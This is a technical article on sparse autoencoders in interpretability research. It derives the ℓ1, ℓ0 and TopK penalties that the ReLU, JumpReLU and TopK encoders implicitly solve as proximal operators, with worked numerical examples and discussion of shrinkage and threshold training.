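# The sparsity penalties implied by ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK in sparse autoencoders

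## Sparse autoencoders, nonnegative factorization and proximal operators

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that re-expresses the internal activity of a larger one. At a chosen point in a language model, such as a layer's output, each token produces an activation vector x of d numbers. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer vector z whose entries are mostly zero, then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions, using the entries of z as weights. Training brings the rebuilt vector closer to x while keeping few entries of z active.

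The main users of sparse autoencoders are researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Individual neurons are poor units of analysis because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual hypothesis is that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space, with many more directions than neurons and only a few active on any given token. If that is right, a sparse decomposition has a fair chance of finding those directions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) lists entries of z that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, to sycophantic phrases and to Hebrew script. Researchers also steer models by strengthening or weakening such directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the oversight of AI systems among the common high-stakes uses.

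*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), traces the problem underlying sparse autoencoders to sparse coding, which neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers developed in the 1990s to describe images and other signals with a few basis elements each. Classical sparse coding runs an iterative algorithm on every input to find its best sparse description, which does not scale to the volume of activations a language model produces. The autoencoder replaces the algorithm with one matrix multiplication followed by one simple nonlinear function. Each of the popular choices for that function exactly solves a small optimization problem with its own sparsity penalty, and that penalty identifies the sparse-coding problem the encoder approximates.

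### Encoder, activation function and decoder

The network has one hidden layer, and three equations describe it:

u = Wᵀx + b_e

z = σ(u)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first two lines are the encoder. The matrix W has d rows and m columns, with m much larger than d, and the pre-activation vector u has m entries. The activation function σ turns u into the code z, whose entries are called latents. The support of z is the set of latents that are nonzero for a given input. The last line is the decoder, which outputs the reconstruction x̂. Its matrix D is called the dictionary, and the columns d₁, …, d_m are called atoms. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) gave every autoencoder in their experiments sixteen times as many latents as the activation vector has entries.

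Implementations differ slightly. The general form in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) subtracts the decoder bias b from x before multiplying by the encoder weights. The encoder can compute the same functions either way, since b_e can absorb the extra term −Wᵀb, but the subtraction makes the encoder look more like the formula derived below.

The ReLU activation function replaces the negative entries of a vector with zero, and its shifted version first subtracts a constant λ from every entry. JumpReLU keeps an entry if it reaches a threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero. TopK keeps the k largest entries, except any that are negative, and sets the rest to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) traces ReLU sparse autoencoders to Bricken and colleagues in 2023 and the JumpReLU version to Rajamanoharan and colleagues in 2024. Gao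 and colleagues introduced the TopK version, also in 2024.

A four-entry example makes the differences visible. Take

u = (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −2.0).

Plain ReLU gives (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0). ReLU with a shift of 0.5 gives (2.5, 0.7, 0, 0), JumpReLU with θ = 1 gives (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0), and TopK with k = 1 gives (3.0, 0, 0, 0). The shifted ReLU and JumpReLU outputs have the same support but different nonzero values. All four functions set the −2.0 to zero, although it is the second largest entry in magnitude.

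### The codes as a nonnegative factorization

Suppose a researcher collects n activation vectors and places them side by side as the columns of a matrix X, with the n codes as the columns of a matrix Z. The decoder equation, applied to all columns at once, becomes

X ≈ DZ + b,

where b stands for the same bias added to every column. Since all three activation functions output only zeros and positive numbers, Z is nonnegative. Nothing restricts the signs in D. A latent can therefore add its atom to the reconstruction in varying amounts but can never subtract it, while the atom itself may point anywhere.

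Ding, Li and Jordan (2008) named this mixed arrangement semi-nonnegative matrix factorization in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*. They studied factorizations X ≈ FGᵀ in which X and F may have entries of either sign and only G must be nonnegative. This sits between the singular value decomposition, which doesn't restrict signs, and ordinary nonnegative matrix factorization, which requires the data and both factors to be nonnegative. Below, "nonnegative factorization" always means the mixed kind, with Z nonnegative and D free.

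Ding and colleagues arrived at semi-nonnegative matrix factorization from k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to one of several cluster centres. This is equivalent to a factorization where the columns of F are the centres and each data point's code contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Allowing any nonnegative values in the code loosens that assignment and cannot worsen the best fit. In their worked example, which approximated a 5-by-7 matrix of mixed signs with two basis vectors, requiring nonnegative codes raised the residual only slightly, from 0.27940 for the unrestricted singular value decomposition to 0.27944.

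In a sparse autoencoder, nonnegativity alone restricts even less, because the dictionary is so large. Only d + 1 well-chosen atoms are needed to write every vector of length d exactly as a nonnegative combination (for example, the d coordinate directions plus one atom pointing opposite to their sum). With m far above d, a perfect factorization is easy to get and reveals nothing about the data. Anything the codes reveal must come from the sparsity requirement, so its exact form matters. Even with sparsity, the dictionary is not fully determined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the order of its columns is arbitrary and warns against treating the result as "the" unique feature basis.

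### Penalties and proximal operators

Two standard penalties measure how sparse a code is. The ℓ1 penalty ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, which for a nonnegative code is just their sum. The ℓ0 penalty ‖z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries. For a code with a single entry, z = 3 has an ℓ1 penalty of 3 and z = 0.1 has an ℓ1 penalty of 0.1, but both have an ℓ0 penalty of 1. People usually mean the ℓ0 count when they talk about sparsity, but it is awkward to train on because, as Barez and colleagues explain, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so it gives gradient descent no signal. The ℓ1 penalty does provide a gradient, but it also shrinks every active latent.

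A hard constraint can also be written as a penalty, using the indicator function. For a set C, the indicator ι_C(z) is 0 if z lies in C and +∞ otherwise. Adding the indicator of the nonnegative numbers to an objective leaves its value unchanged at z = 2 and makes it infinite at z = −2, so no minimizer can be negative.

The proximal operator connects penalties to activation functions. For a penalty r, it maps a vector u to

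prox_r(u) = the z that minimizes ½‖z − u‖² + r(z).

*Proximal Algorithms* (Parikh and Boyd, 2013) describes the proximal operator's output as a compromise between making r small and staying near u. When r is an indicator function, the output is the projection of u onto the allowed set, which is the point in the set closest to u. The proximal operator of the nonnegativity indicator is therefore ReLU, since it maps negative numbers to 0 and leaves nonnegative numbers unchanged (−2.0 becomes 0, and 1.2 stays 1.2).

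The two penalties give different results for the same input, for example when u = 1.2, z is constrained to be nonnegative, and the penalty weight is λ = 0.5.

- With the ℓ1 penalty the objective is ½(z − 1.2)² + 0.5z. Its minimum lies at z = 0.7, where it equals 0.475. Leaving the entry at 1.2 would give 0.6, and setting it to zero would give 0.72.
- With the ℓ0 penalty every positive z incurs the same 0.5, so the only candidates are z = 1.2, with a total of 0.5, and z = 0, with 0.72. The entry stays at 1.2. For u = 0.4 the comparison goes the other way, 0.5 against 0.08, and the output is 0.

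The shifted ReLU and the JumpReLU gave these values for the second and third entries of the example vector, except for the ℓ1 case at 0.4, which is also zero.

We can check one entry at a time because both penalties are sums over entries, and Parikh and Boyd show that the proximal operator of such a sum acts on each entry separately. A limit of k nonzero entries doesn't separate this way, because whether one latent stays nonzero depends on the others.

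Parikh and Boyd assume throughout that the penalty is convex, which guarantees exactly one minimizer. The ℓ0 penalty is not convex, so ties can occur. With λ = 0.5 and u = 1, keeping the entry and deleting it both give a total of 0.5, so both are minimizers. In this case, where the entry equals the threshold, some definitions of JumpReLU keep it and others delete it, but the choice makes no substantive difference.

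### One proximal gradient step gives the encoder

Fix a dictionary D and a bias b. Sparse coding looks for the code that minimizes

½‖x − Dz − b‖² + λR(z),

where R is a sparsity penalty and λ > 0 sets its strength. The first term is smooth and the second generally is not. The proximal gradient method deals with them in turn: it takes an ordinary gradient step on the smooth term, then applies the proximal operator of the penalty. With step size μ, the update is

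z_new = prox_{μλR}(z − μDᵀ(Dz + b − x)),

since Dᵀ(Dz + b − x) is the gradient of the reconstruction term.

Now start from z = 0. The product Dz vanishes and the gradient becomes Dᵀ(b − x). A step of size μ = 1 lands on

z_new = prox_{λR}(Dᵀx − Dᵀb).

Entry i of the vector in parentheses is the inner product of atom d_i with x − b, which measures how strongly the input points along that atom. The proximal operator then determines how much of each entry remains.

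The last move is to cut the encoder loose from the dictionary. Zhu and colleagues replace D by a trainable matrix W and −Dᵀb by a trainable bias b_e, which gives

z = prox_{λR}(Wᵀx + b_e).

This is the encoder from the start of the section, with the proximal operator in place of σ. An encoder that keeps W = D is called tied.

The step size of 1 is larger than the method's theory allows. For convex problems, Parikh and Boyd give convergence for fixed steps up to 1/L, and mention that anything below 2/L works, where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. If the atoms have length 1, the eigenvalues of DᵀD add up to m and at most d of them are nonzero, so L is at least m/d. For a dictionary sixteen times wider than the activation vector, the 2/L limit is therefore at most 1/8. Training can compensate, because a step of size μ corresponds to W = μD with a penalty weight of μλ, and the encoder can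 learn both. So μ = 1 is best read as a convention that simplifies the formula.

The encoder does not necessarily solve the sparse-coding problem. The proximal operator exactly solves the small problem centred on u, but treating its output as the solution to the full problem in x is an approximation, and a single step is generally not enough when atoms overlap. The encoder gap is the difference between the code a trained encoder outputs and the code that solves the penalized problem for the same dictionary.

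### Where the derivation comes from

Unrolling turns the steps of an optimization algorithm into the layers of a network. The review *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019) dates the earliest work to Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*. They truncated ISTA, the proximal gradient method for the ℓ1 penalty, after a fixed number of iterations and trained its matrices and thresholds to predict the optimal codes. Their baseline, which stops after the first thresholding, multiplies the input by a learned matrix and shrinks each entry towards zero. It differs from a sparse autoencoder's encoder only in that it shrinks entries of both signs, so negative code entries can survive.

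Their experiments also give some reason to replace D with a learned W. On 10-by-10 image patches, they measured the squared distance between predicted and optimal codes. One iteration of FISTA, an accelerated ISTA whose weights come directly from the dictionary, had an error of 21 for codes of length 100 and 22 for codes of length 400. The trained single layer reduced the error to 3.29 and 4.82, and one more learned iteration reduced it to 1.50 and 2.45. These encoders were trained to predict the optimal code, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input, so the results apply to sparse autoencoders at best by analogy.

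Hard thresholding, the two-sided relative of JumpReLU, received the same treatment before interpretability researchers took it up. *Deep Learning Methods for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2020) describes a "deep ℓ0 encoder" that unrolls an algorithm built on it. Zhu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) applied the approach to the three activation functions of current sparse autoencoders. They prove the following correspondences, where z ≥ 0 means that the code z has no negative entries.

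| Activation | Entry i of the output | Implied penalty R(z) | Relation of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted ReLU | max(u_i − λ, 0) | ‖z‖₁, with z ≥ 0 | shift = λ |
| JumpReLU | u_i if u_i ≥ θ, otherwise 0 | ‖z‖₀, with z ≥ 0 | θ = √(2λ) |
| TopK | max(u_i, 0) if u_i is among the k largest, otherwise 0 | 0 if z ≥ 0 and ‖z‖₀ ≤ k, otherwise +∞ | same k; λ plays no role |

Hindupur and colleagues had already described ReLU and TopK as projections onto constraint sets. JumpReLU did not fit as a single projection, and they wrote it as a ReLU plus a thresholded step. Allowing penalties with finite values puts all three functions in one family.

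The third column gives the implied penalty, whose proximal operator is the given activation function. It can differ from the training penalty, which is the sparsity term in the training loss. A TopK autoencoder has no training penalty because its activation function already limits each code to at most k nonzero entries. The usual ReLU autoencoder uses plain ReLU, which is the first row with λ = 0. Its implied penalty only requires codes to be nonnegative, and the ℓ1 term is in the training loss.

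## Shifted ReLU and the nonnegative ℓ1 penalty

The ℓ1 penalty is a sum over entries, so the first row of the table needs a proof for one entry only. For a pre-activation u and a weight λ, the problem is to minimize

½(z − u)² + λz over z ≥ 0.

Completing the square turns the objective into

½(z − (u − λ))² + λu − ½λ².

The last two terms do not contain z, so they do not affect the minimizer. The first term is half the squared distance from z to u − λ. The nonnegative number closest to u − λ is u − λ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the minimizer is max(u − λ, 0).

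Subtracting λ = 0.5 from each entry of the example vector (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −2.0) gives (2.5, 0.7, −0.1, −2.5). Setting the negative entries to zero then gives (2.5, 0.7, 0, 0).

The result predates its use in interpretability. *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016) equates nonnegative soft thresholding with a shifted ReLU, and *Deeply-Sparse Signal rePresentations (DS2P)* (2018) derives it from the same one-dimensional problem. Without the constraint z ≥ 0, the ℓ1 penalty leads to ordinary soft thresholding, which the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) writes as max(|u| − λ, 0) times the sign of u. This function would change the −2.0 to −1.5 instead of setting it to zero.

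Plain ReLU, the case λ = 0, only projects its input onto the nonnegative vectors, as *A Bregman Proximal Viewpoint on Neural Operators* (2026) also notes. It has no sparsity penalty, so it leaves every positive input unchanged, including the 0.4 in the example and even a value as small as 0.0001.

However, a shifted ReLU with encoder bias b_e is the same function of x as a plain ReLU with encoder bias b_e − λ. So an encoder that uses plain ReLU can still have a positive λ, absorbed into its biases.

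### Reading λ from a tied encoder

The proximal gradient step gives the bias that an encoder would have with no penalty at all, which is −d_i·b for latent i. Anything the trained bias subtracts beyond that is the penalty. For a tied encoder, the two ways of writing the ReLU's input must agree:

d_i·x + b_e,i = d_i·(x − b) − λ_i.

This gives b_e,i = −d_i·b − λ_i, and therefore

λ_i = −(b_e,i + d_i·b).

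Each latent has its own bias and therefore its own λ_i, so the implied penalty is the weighted sum λ₁z₁ + … + λ_m z_m with z ≥ 0. The proof above still applies because it treats each entry separately.

For example, in two dimensions, the atom d_i = (0.6, 0.8) and decoder bias b = (1.0, 0.5) give d_i·b = 1.0. If the trained encoder bias is −1.3, then λ_i = −(−1.3 + 1.0) = 0.3. For the input x = (2.0, 1.5), d_i·(x − b) = 1.4, and the encoder outputs d_i·x − 1.3 = 2.4 − 1.3 = 1.1, which is smaller by λ_i.

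Now suppose the trained bias is −0.8, which is still negative. Then λ_i = −(−0.8 + 1.0) = −0.2, and the same input gives 1.6, more than the inner product of 1.4. The completed square holds for either sign of λ, so the encoder still minimizes an objective, but that objective now contains the term −0.2z, which rewards activity because it decreases as z grows. The latent fires at 0.2 even when x = b, where there is nothing left to reconstruct. The sign of the raw bias therefore does not reliably show whether a latent has a sparsity penalty.

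The formula depends on how the implementation handles the decoder bias b. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) uses a ReLU baseline from Bricken and colleagues that subtracts b from x before multiplying by the encoder weights. With tied weights, λ_i is then −b_e,i, the negative of the encoder bias. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) allows the vector subtracted from the input, b_pre, to differ from b, in which case λ_i = −(b_e,i + d_i·(b − b_pre)).

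Most current encoders are untied. If column i of W is a positive multiple μ_i of d_i, the penalty interpretation still holds with b_e,i/μ_i in place of b_e,i. If the column points in another direction, the difference between the encoder's inner product and the atom's changes with x. No single λ_i can capture this difference, so the formula is at best an approximation.

### The ℓ1 term in the training loss

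The usual loss for a ReLU autoencoder is ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖z‖₁. Papers generally write the coefficient as λ, but we write α to distinguish it from the implied λ_i. The α term applies only during training, whereas we can compute the λ_i from a trained tied encoder without knowing its training loss.

With a single latent whose atom has length 1, the ReLU shift is half the ℓ1 coefficient α. Let v be the inner product of the atom with x − b. The part of the loss that depends on z is (z − v)² + αz, which is twice ½(z − v)² + (α/2)z. The minimum over z ≥ 0 is at z = max(v − α/2, 0), which is exactly the output of a tied encoder with λ_i = α/2.

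Training can also lower the code without using the bias. If a latent always fires at strength 2 and α = 1, the best code is 1.5. The encoder can reach this value by subtracting 0.5, which gives λ_i = 0.5, or by multiplying its weights by 0.75, which gives λ_i = 0. Both give the same loss. For a latent whose strength varies, subtraction fits better, but α alone still doesn't determine λ_i.

A positive shift can also arise without an ℓ1 term. *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features* (Konda, Memisevic and Krueger, 2014) studied tied autoencoders with other regularizers, such as corrupting the inputs or penalizing the hidden units' derivatives. On whitened patches of natural images, these autoencoders tended to learn large negative biases. The correction d_i·b is probably small on such data, so the negative biases amount to positive λ_i. Konda and colleagues' explanation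 is that the bias selects which units help reconstruct a given input.

### Does λ tend to zero in ReLU autoencoders?

Zhu and colleagues go further, identifying the ReLU autoencoder with an ℓ1 penalty whose weight tends to zero, and JumpReLU and TopK with ℓ0 penalties whose weight does not vanish. They offer this as a "principled explanation" of why JumpReLU and TopK had outperformed ReLU in earlier work.

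Zhu and colleagues are right about the activation function taken alone. *A Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications* (2021) similarly concludes that a ReLU layer without biases in a convolutional network does not count as sparse. But sparse autoencoders have biases, and Zhu and colleagues concede in their appendix that a positive λ is equivalent to a bias that suppresses small activations, and that gradient descent can learn a separate bias for each latent. Once the bias is learned, writing λ = 0 is a choice of notation and can't explain a difference in performance. Their slides for ICLR 2026 give the ReLU autoencoder an ordinary λ‖z‖₁ penalty and leave out the limit.

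An experiment in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) gives more direct evidence, although it was run for another purpose. Wright and Sharkey took ReLU autoencoders trained with an ℓ1 term, removed the term and continued training. In one variant they froze every encoder and decoder direction and trained only the encoder biases and one scale factor per latent. The codes became drastically less sparse. Multiplying a latent by a nonzero factor cannot switch it on or off, so the biases must have caused the change. Much of the original sparsity evidently came from the ℓ1 term keeping the biases lower than is best for reconstruction alone.

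Trained ReLU autoencoders are also very sparse in absolute terms. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) trained some with 196,608 latents on Google's language model Gemma-7B. One of them, at layer 20, averaged 10.4 active latents per token. In a tied encoder with every λ_i at zero, a latent would fire whenever x − b had a positive inner product with its atom, which might be about half the time for a typical atom.

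A non-vanishing weight cannot explain TopK's advantage, because λ plays no role in TopK's implied penalty. Zhu and colleagues also did not test the explanation, since their experiments compare JumpReLU, TopK and their own AbsTopK but include no ReLU autoencoder.

More plausibly, ReLU's weakness is that the encoder can get sparsity from a positive λ_i but loses accuracy in doing so. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) illustrates this with a latent whose pre-activation is often slightly positive when its feature is absent. Lowering the bias removes these false positives but also makes the true activations too small.

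The earlier paper on gated autoencoders gives numbers for a similar toy model in which a feature is present half the time. The input's projection onto the encoder direction is normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the feature is absent, and mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 when it is present. A ReLU that starts at 0 fires in half of the cases where the feature is absent. Moving the start to 1 reduces that to about 16%, but a projection of 2 then produces an output of 1. Doubling the output restores the average to 2 but also doubles the spread around it. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 has the same false-positive rate and still outputs 2 for a projection of 2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn that they haven't tested the toy model empirically and that it "could be totally off".

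### Shrinkage and its measurement

This loss of magnitude is called shrinkage. A shifted ReLU subtracts the same λ from every latent that stays active, so weak activations lose a larger fraction of their value. In the running example, the 3.0 loses 17% and the 1.2 loses 42%. Statisticians have known the effect since the 1990s from the Lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), a regression method with an ℓ1 penalty.

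Wright and Sharkey derived soft thresholding for sparse autoencoders from the training loss. They considered a single feature that is either absent or present with strength g, and a loss that averages the squared error over the d dimensions and adds c times the ℓ1 norm. When the feature is present, the best activation is g − cd/2, or zero if g is less than cd/2, so λ = cd/2. This result does not depend on how often the feature occurs.

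They then trained one autoencoder on the output of each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model with d = 512. Each autoencoder had 2,048 latents and an ℓ1 coefficient of 0.002, for which the formula predicts that every active latent loses 0.512. The reconstruction was on average 84% to 89% as long as the input in the first five layers, and 99.5% as long in the last.

These ratios overstate shrinkage, because an imperfect reconstruction comes out short even when its scale is right. If the squared error is 20% of the input's squared length, the best-scaled reconstruction has a root-mean-square length of only √0.8, or 89%, of the input's. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out this effect and use a measure that avoids it, the relative reconstruction bias

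γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂·x],

where E is the average over inputs. Dividing every reconstruction by γ minimizes the squared error, so γ = 1 means that no overall rescaling would help, and γ < 1 means that the reconstructions are too small. If x̂ were always 0.8x, γ would be 0.8. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), on autoencoders for specialized domains, derives the same measure.

On Gemma-7B's layer 20, γ was 0.997 for a ReLU autoencoder with about 125 active latents per token and 0.773 for one with 10.4 active latents. For attention outputs at the same layer, γ ranged from 0.895 with 330 active latents to 0.715 with 11. Stronger ℓ1 penalties generally went with more shrinkage (lower γ), as expected from the derivation.

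Seven of the nine ReLU autoencoders at layer 6 did not fit this pattern. Their γ was above 1, and as high as 1.606 in one of them, so their reconstructions were too large. Fewer than a quarter of the latents were alive in each of the seven, which suggests that training had gone wrong in some other way. Because γ is a single number for the whole autoencoder, it cannot show whether each latent loses the same amount.

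Wright and Sharkey compared each latent's average activation before and after retraining the decoder without the ℓ1 term. If every latent had lost the same constant, the amount restored should not depend on how strongly or how often the latent fires. The correlation between the amount restored and the logarithm of strength was close to zero (−0.078), though it rose to 0.378 once they controlled for frequency. The correlation with the logarithm of frequency was 0.569, which the single-feature derivation does not predict. They suspect that interference between features makes rare latents noisier, and retraining the decoder cannot repair noise in the encoder. The constant loss is thus only a fair first approximation for latents in a trained autoencoder.

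### Remedies

The simplest fix keeps the same latents active and corrects only their values. Wright and Sharkey froze the encoder, multiplied each latent by a learned factor and trained without the ℓ1 term. This reduced the squared error by 6% and the perplexity gap by 16%. The perplexity gap is the rise in the language model's prediction error when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Retraining the dictionary and decoder bias as well increased these reductions to 9% and 24%.

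Two experiments show that shrinkage accounts for only part of the gap between ReLU autoencoders and their successors. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took ReLU autoencoders trained on a one-layer language model, froze their directions and learned a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to their gated autoencoders, which use separate computations to select latents and to estimate their values. Gao and colleagues fixed the decoder and the set of active latents, then searched for the nonnegative values that best reconstruct each input. The values rose on average for ReLU autoencoders but not for TopK ones. Reconstruction improved for both, but part of the gap between them remained.

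The remaining difference must lie in which latents the encoder selects and in the dictionary itself. Training with the ℓ1 term shapes both, and adjusting the latents' values afterward can't change either, so later methods change the training. Gated autoencoders apply the ℓ1 term only to the computation that selects latents, JumpReLU autoencoders train on an ℓ0 penalty, and TopK autoencoders need no sparsity penalty. On Gemma-7B's layer 20, with 8 to 16 active latents per token, γ stayed between 0.997 and 1.004 for the gated autoencoders but fell to about 0.8 for the ReLU versions.

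## JumpReLU and the nonnegative ℓ0 penalty

Like the ℓ1 penalty, the ℓ0 penalty is a sum over entries, so a proof for one entry is enough. For a pre-activation u and a weight λ > 0, the problem is to minimize

½(z − u)² + λ·1[z ≠ 0] over z ≥ 0,

where 1[z ≠ 0] equals 1 if z is nonzero and 0 otherwise.

At z = 0 the objective equals ½u². Every positive z adds the same penalty λ, so only the squared term varies among positive values. If u ≤ 0, the minimizer is z = 0, because any positive z is farther from u and also adds λ. If u > 0, the squared term vanishes at z = u, where the objective equals λ. The minimizer is then u when λ < ½u², or equivalently u > √(2λ), and 0 when u is smaller than √(2λ). This is JumpReLU with threshold θ = √(2λ).

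With λ = 0.5, the threshold is 1. In the example vector (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −2.0), keeping the 3.0 gives a total of 0.5, while setting it to zero gives 4.5. As computed earlier, the 1.2 is kept and the 0.4 is set to zero. For the −2.0, z = 0 gives a total of 2.0 and any positive z gives more than 2.5, so the output is (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0). Without the constraint z ≥ 0, the −2.0 would also be kept, because keeping it would add only 0.5.

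The tie at u = θ does not affect this result. In *A Characterization of Proximity Operators*, Gribonval and Nikolova (2018) count any function that always picks one of the minimizers as a proximity operator. JumpReLU therefore qualifies whether it keeps the tied entry, as Zhu and colleagues define it, or sets it to zero, as in the code that Rajamanoharan and colleagues published in *Jumping Ahead*.

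The jump at θ matters more than the tie there because it rules out every convex penalty. A JumpReLU latent never takes a value between 0 and θ. With θ = 1, for example, inputs of 0.99 and 1.01 produce outputs of 0 and 1.01. The proximal operator of a convex penalty never puts two outputs further apart than their inputs, so it can't produce this jump.

### The factor of ½

Rajamanoharan and colleagues train on the loss

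‖x − x̂‖² + α‖z‖₀,

where α is again the training coefficient and the squared error has no ½ in front of it. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same loss for the Qwen3 language models. Without the ½, the one-entry comparison is between α and u², so the threshold is √α. Halving the whole objective shows that the two forms agree, with λ = α/2, just as for the ℓ1 coefficient. But anyone who puts α = 0.5 into the formula √(2λ) gets a threshold of 1 instead of 0.71, and deletes an entry of 0.8 that should have stayed.

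*Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues, 2023) uses both conventions, including the ½ in its general objective but deriving hard thresholding from an objective without it. The threshold also depends on the step size of the proximal gradient method. *ℓ0 Factor Analysis* (2024) gives it as √(2γC) for a penalty weight C and a step size γ. An encoder with W = μD corresponds to a step of size μ, so a threshold of θ implies a penalty weight of θ²/(2μ) in the full sparse-coding problem, although the weight in the small problem centred on u is still θ²/2.

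### A separate price for each latent

JumpReLU autoencoders normally learn one threshold per latent, so the implied penalty becomes

λ₁·1[z₁ ≠ 0] + … + λ_m·1[z_m ≠ 0], with z ≥ 0 and λ_i = θ_i²/2.

Each λ_i is the penalty for making latent i nonzero, whatever its value. A latent with a threshold of 2 has four times the penalty of one with a threshold of 1. These penalties are comparable only if the atoms have equal length, because doubling an atom and halving its latent leaves the reconstruction unchanged but divides the penalty by four. Rajamanoharan and colleagues hold every atom at length 1 during training.

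The training loss uses the same α for every latent, so the differences among the λ_i must come from the data and the course of training. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post by a practitioner, bases its theoretical argument for JumpReLU on these separate penalties. It contrasts JumpReLU with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that enforces a single threshold for the whole autoencoder.

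A gated autoencoder's implied penalty can differ from the penalty used to train it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a gated autoencoder is equivalent to one with a JumpReLU activation if the computation that selects latents shares weights with the one that estimates their values. It then has an implied ℓ0 penalty, although its training loss contains an ℓ1 term.

A JumpReLU encoder can also have an ℓ1 penalty hidden in its biases. Suppose a tied encoder's bias lowers the pre-activation of latent i to s_i below d_i·(x − b). Completing the square as for the shifted ReLU gives the implied penalty

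s_i z_i + (θ_i²/2)·1[z_i ≠ 0], with z_i ≥ 0.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, s_i was 0.3 and the inner product was 1.4. With θ_i = 1, the latent stays active, but subtracting s_i still reduces its value to 1.1. JumpReLU makes such a bias unnecessary but still allows it.

### Training a threshold when the loss is flat

For any one input, a small change in θ_i has no effect unless the threshold crosses the pre-activation u_i. The loss is therefore flat in θ_i almost everywhere, so backpropagation gives the threshold a gradient of zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues address this by noting that training should lower the average loss over all inputs, which is not flat in θ_i.

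A case with one latent shows why. Let its atom have length 1 and let u = d·(x − b). Switching the latent off adds u² to the squared error, and switching it on adds α to the penalty. If the threshold rises from θ to θ + δ, the latent switches off for inputs whose pre-activations lie between those values. For small δ that is a fraction p(θ)δ of all inputs, where p is the probability density of u. Each of them adds about θ² in error and saves α, so the slope of the average loss is

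(θ² − α)·p(θ).

Below √α the slope is negative and gradient descent raises the threshold. Above √α it lowers the threshold.

With many latents the formula has the same shape:

slope in θ_i = (average of J_i over inputs with u_i = θ_i, minus α) × p_i(θ_i).

Here J_i is the increase in squared error from switching off latent i when its value is θ_i.

No finite batch contains inputs with u_i exactly equal to θ_i, so training has to estimate the slope from inputs nearby. Kernel density estimation does this by counting the samples inside a small window and dividing by the window's width ε, called the bandwidth. Rajamanoharan and colleagues build the estimate into backpropagation with a straight-through estimator, which leaves the forward computation alone but substitutes an invented derivative in the backward pass. If u_i is within ε/2 of θ_i, they set the derivative of JumpReLU with respect to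 θ_i to −θ_i/ε and the derivative of the count to −1/ε. Elsewhere both are zero. For a batch of N inputs the resulting gradient is

(1/(Nε)) × the sum of (I_i − α) over inputs in the window, with I_i = 2θ_i d_i·(x − x̂).

Suppose 8 of the 4,096 inputs in a batch fall in a window of width 0.001. The estimated density is 8/(4,096 × 0.001), or about 1.95, and the gradient is this density times the average of I_i − α over those 8 inputs.

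The estimate contains I_i where the exact formula has J_i. The residual x − x̂ excludes latent i's contribution for inputs just above the threshold but includes it for inputs just below. In the one-latent case with θ = √α, each input just above the threshold contributes −α to the sum and each input just below contributes +α. These contributions cancel if the window contains the same number of inputs on each side of the threshold, which is nearly true when the window is narrow.

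A wider window includes more inputs, which makes the estimate less noisy, but it may contain unequal numbers of inputs above and below the threshold. If 60% of the inputs in the window lie below the threshold, the one-latent balance falls from √α to about 0.91√α. Rajamanoharan and colleagues scaled their activations to a mean squared length of 1, tried several bandwidths and chose 0.001. Replacing the rectangular window with a triangular or Gaussian one made little difference.

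In their code, the count passes no gradient to the pre-activations, so the α term acts only on the thresholds, and the weights and biases are trained on reconstruction error alone. No term in this loss directly favors the subtraction s_i that would bring shrinkage back.

### Where a trained threshold stops

The slope formula also shows how a trained threshold relates to the proximal one. Let r be the residual without latent i, which is x − b minus the contributions of all the other active latents. With latent i switched off the squared error is ‖r‖². With the latent on at θ_i it is ‖r − θ_i d_i‖². The difference is

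J_i = 2θ_i d_i·r − θ_i²‖d_i‖²,

which is the expression in the appendix to *Jumping Ahead*. Where inputs occur near the threshold, θ_i stops moving when the average of J_i over inputs with u_i = θ_i equals α.

The comparison with the proximal threshold is our own calculation. Take atoms of length 1 and suppose that d_i·r averages cθ_i over inputs at the threshold. The condition becomes (2c − 1)θ_i² = α, so

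θ_i = √(α/(2c − 1)).

If c = 1, the pre-activation correctly measures what is left for latent i to reconstruct, and the trained threshold equals the proximal value, √α. If c = 0.8, the threshold is √(α/0.6), or about 1.29√α, and the implied penalty θ_i²/2 is 0.83α instead of 0.50α.

The value of c easily falls below 1 when atoms overlap. For example, a tied encoder might have u_i = d_i·(x − b) = 1 while one other latent is active at 2, with an atom whose inner product with d_i is 0.1. That latent accounts for 0.2 of the pre-activation, so d_i·r is only 0.8. A higher threshold removes some of the false activations that such overlaps can cause. But θ_i is a single number, so it can correct only for the average overlap, while the other latents' contribution changes from input to input.

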